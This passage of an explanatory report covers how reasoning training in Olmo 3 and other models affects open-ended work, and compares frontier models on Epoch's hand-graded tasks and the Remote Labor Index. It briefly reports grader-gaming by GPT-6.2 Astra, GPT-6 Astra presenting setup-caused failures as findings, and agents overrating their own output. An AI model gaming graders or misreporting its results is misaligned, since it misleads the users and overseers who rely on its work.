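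The response format could also have caused the narrowing, since a model that plans every story in the same way may keep arriving at the same story. If so, suppressing the trace should restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that it did not do so in any task, and that the narrowing is therefore in the model's weights. But in their figures, diversity doubled on one set of summaries, from 0.161 to 0.323, and rose considerably on two others. Averaged over all 15 tasks, suppression recovered about 12% of the lost diversity, nearly all of it in summaries. Those summaries were also much worse, and bad summaries can differ simply by going wrong in different ways.

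The conclusion therefore holds for most tasks, including advice and stories. It applies only to final answers, and the traces behind 16 similar answers might contain quite different ideas.

### What a direct-answer model kept from the traces

Ai2 started the Instruct model from the Think model's supervised checkpoint rather than the base model, then fine-tuned it on examples without traces. In a trial with the 7B model, starting from the Think checkpoint raised the MATH score from 60.3 to 65.9 and LiveCodeBench from 13.0 to 17.1, while AlpacaEval barely changed, from 27.0 to 27.1. The answers stayed about as short and contained no leftover deliberation. Morrison and colleagues likewise report better mathematics and code without longer outputs.

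So training on reasoning traces can benefit a model even after it stops writing them, although this benefit did not extend to chat. It is less clear that the benefit comes from the deliberation in the traces, because the model trained on them had seen about two million extra examples, many with worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. A fair control would have trained on the same solutions with the traces removed.

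The detour also complicates a finding about where reasoning models and chat models diverge. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between gambles, such as a sure payment and a 70% chance of a larger one. Reasoning models, including Olmo 3 Think, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Chat models did so less often, and the order of the options affected their choices more.

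When Ge and colleagues tested the Olmo checkpoints stage by stage, they found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggested that supervised fine-tuning separates the two types. But Instruct had already been through the Think model's supervised stage. If their suggestion is right, Instruct probably became more consistent in its choices at that stage and lost that consistency when it learned to answer without a reasoning trace. Their test used variations on only three pairs of gambles, each with a best answer that a model can calculate, so the results may be weak evidence about decisions like the job abroad.

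### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the 7B base model. Training on mathematics raised AIME scores quickly over the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, but it had little effect on open-ended writing. GPT-4.1-mini picked the trained model's stories over the base model's 49.9% of the time, and the WildBench score rose from −2.0 to −1.7. Huan, Ren and Bhaskar had all found the same lack of transfer.

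Rewarding chat directly helped somewhat more. The RL-Zero model trained on general chat scored −0.2 on WildBench and beat the base model on 76.7% of the Alpaca instructions. After supervised fine-tuning on traces, the same base model scored 4.3 on WildBench. Bhaskar and colleagues got much larger chat gains from base models without a warm start, so this weak result may be due more to Ai2's judge, prompts or training length than to a general limit of reinforcement learning.

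Reinforcement learning on this base model needs a real reward signal. When Ettinger and colleagues assigned rewards at random, no benchmark score improved, so the gains in mathematics did not come merely from more practice with the format.

RL-Zero started from a base model that had already seen examples of reasoning, because Ai2 deliberately included reasoning traces in the last part of its training. To see whether this mattered, Ai2 compared two early versions of the base model. In the version with too few reasoning examples, responses stayed the same length throughout reinforcement learning, and the model did not learn to backtrack or check its answers.

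## Frontier models: benchmark scores compared with hand-graded open-ended work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish much less about their strongest models than Ai2 did about Olmo 3, so outsiders mostly have to judge the finished models. Two recent tests did this on open-ended work, with results that at first seem to conflict. In one, no model completed a single task to the standard expected of an employee. In the other, the share of freelance projects that the best model completed to a professional standard rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

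### A research group tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

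Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models and four others on tasks like those Epoch's staff do. On this hand-graded work, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round that tested earlier models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received about the same background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. The score is the share of rubric items that the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain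 that only a score of 100% would make it fine to hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the round, each averaging 65%.

Some rubric items are much easier than others, so the 65% figure doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

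Task selection also partly explains why no model passed any task. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the pass rate will stay near zero even as the models improve. The average score is more informative, but there are so few tasks that a handful could account for much of a 17-point gap.

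Two models can also reach similar index scores in different ways. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 overall. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index built from such benchmarks gives little weight to choosing a good research question or deciding what belongs in a chart.

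Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that developers need benchmarks they can run quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers. Its author suggests that this also holds back training, because a company can't easily improve what it can't measure, and that it partly explains why reasoning helps more with mathematics than with writing. The small writing gains in the R²-Write pilot study are consistent with this.

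Mowshowitz offers another possible reason for GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score. He finds the model extremely capable but poor at working out what a user wants, and "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", a skill human graders would not reward in the same way. His impression comes from using the model and from other people's reports, and it can't explain results on benchmarks with fixed answers.

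The order can reverse on other professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design, though they call it bad at software engineering. Hong's result is therefore good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ greatly in open-ended work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at such work in general.

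### First attempts and missed findings

Several of the weaknesses in Hong's November test were failures to do what deliberation is supposed to do. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Without checking the cause, it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues point out that the fault lay in the setup. A researcher who saw that many blank results would probably have looked at a few of them before drawing any conclusion, and would soon have found the limit.

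GPT-6 Astra could presumably have diagnosed this fault if someone had asked about it, but it didn't check for it on its own. In a mathematics problem, a contradiction or an impossible value often prompts such a check, but a badly designed experiment can produce a neat table with no obvious sign of error.

Models' preference for their own work matters for the same reason. A model that rates its first draft above a better alternative has no reason to revise, no matter how many tokens it has left. Telling it to think longer might then produce a longer defence of the draft.

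However, these observations are about finished work, and the graders could make them without seeing a trace. A model might have considered a second approach in its trace and rejected it for a bad reason, but the finished work would look the same as if it had never considered one.

### From 6 projects to 99

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents (models that can use software and work through many steps) can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. The Decoder reports that the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

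Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

The table combines scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column gives each rate as a number of projects out of 240.

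| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Performance on open-ended work has improved quickly. One of the projects is to animate an advertisement for a tree-care company. There is no single right way to do this, so a model can't pass by matching a known answer.

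The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The researchers adjusted the judge to agree with human grades on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, two to three times the human figures. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

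One project shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry, which is the kind of work that agents do badly. Earlier experiments found judges that favoured length or confident wording, whereas this judge did not examine the work properly.

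### Why both results can be true

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests' results. At a 41.3% pass rate, a model would fail all 11 tasks in Epoch's October round only about 0.3% of the time. The tests must differ in their tasks or grading standards.

The RLI and Epoch use different standards for passing. In the RLI, an agent has to match the work that one freelancer delivered, which may itself have faults. Epoch asks whether it would accept the work from its own staff. The two Claude models that reached a contractor's level on the data-centre task failed by Epoch's standard, but would have passed under a rule more like the RLI's.

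The tasks also differ in how much they leave the model to decide. In an RLI project, a client has already decided what to commission. Several of Epoch's tasks leave more of that decision to the model, which has to choose an experiment or work out which result matters most. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short where the task needed broader judgment.

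Longer projects do not seem to be harder for models, since success on the RLI did not fall as the time a professional had needed rose. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model could therefore do much better at long freelance projects and still do poorly on a short task that depends on noticing the main point.

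A model can also lead on partial credit and still complete few tasks in full. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks built from scattered emails, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each with probability $p$, it meets them all with probability $p^{20}$. That is 2.4% at $p = 0.83$ and 44% at $p = 0.96$. So a 13-point improvement in the chance of meeting each criterion could raise the completion rate by about as much as the RLI score rose. Real criteria aren't independent, and the RLI uses an overall comparison instead of a checklist, but this example shows how a model can score about 82% on Epoch's rubrics without finishing any task, and how quickly that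 might change.

The agents in the RLI tests also had help from a separate critic agent. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because it had found that agents "tend to be overly optimistic about their own output", much as Hong did. The critic opens each piece of work, compares it with the brief and sends it back for revision until the work passes or the money runs out. This resembles the loop between writer and judge that produced R²-Write's training examples, but it runs while the model is working and doesn't change the model's weights. Epoch's October round gave models one attempt, so any criticism had to come from the model itself.

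### Training for effort and settings at use

Users can often choose how much a current model reasons. The developer may have trained the model to respond to an effort level, or the software around the model may stop or extend the reasoning trace. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have explained the most about both methods.

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to reason at three levels of effort, according to their model card (2025). A line in the instructions sets the level to low, medium or high, and the same weights produce longer reasoning traces on average at higher levels. The card does not give enough detail about the data and rewards for anyone to reproduce that training.

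Qwen's technical report for Qwen3 (2025) describes both mechanisms in one model family. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, Qwen fine-tuned the models on a mixture of examples with reasoning traces and examples with empty traces, each marked by a flag in the prompt, which taught the models to switch thinking on or off. Users can also limit the length of the trace. When the trace reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. Qwen did not train the models specifically for this interruption and reports that their ability to answer from an unfinished trace came from the mixed training.

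Reinforcement learning can also put a price on length. For *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the lengths of several responses to the same problem and computed

$$\lambda_i = 0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group. A correct response gets $\lambda_i$ added to its reward, with some weight. A wrong one gets $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative, and otherwise nothing. If the lengths run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct response gets +0.5 at the short end and −0.5 at the long end, while a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets 0. Moonshot introduced the term gradually because it slowed learning early on.

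A length penalty works well when a program can check which short answers are right. For advice or an essay, training would have to balance the penalty against a judge's score, and a weak judge may not detect what a shorter trace has left out.

For closed models, the effect of the setting is easier to see than the effect of the training. Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with a score of 65 at its "max" setting. Mowshowitz notes that it falls into a tie at 62 at the lower "xhigh" setting, so the three-point difference comes from the setting rather than further training. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the higher score took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and almost four times as many tokens as the median model used.

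Anthropic's optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so an answer can arrive sooner without the model reasoning any less.

### Why the scores don't identify a training method

Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully described how they trained these models, but what they have said suggests that they changed many things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A better score could come from any of these, or from more data or a larger model.

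The RLI's testing conditions also changed. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software than before, with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a high effort setting and the critic. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from that setup. It can't explain the whole rise, because the three models shared most of the setup and still scored from 6.3% to 15.8%. Comparing the three is still slightly uneven, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, to allow for its higher price per token.

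The causes of the weaknesses are no easier to identify, because several would produce the same behaviour in Hong's test. A model might rely on its first attempt because its supervised examples showed finished work without discarded drafts, because reinforcement learning rewarded quick, presentable answers, or because the agent software encouraged it to submit early.

Running one model at two effort levels, with the same tools and no critic, would show whether longer reasoning improves this kind of work. Finding out which training stage produced the reasoning would require hand-grading checkpoints from before and after each stage. Ai2's releases make that possible for Olmo 3, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks. Olmo's checkpoints would probably all fail, so only partial scores could distinguish them.
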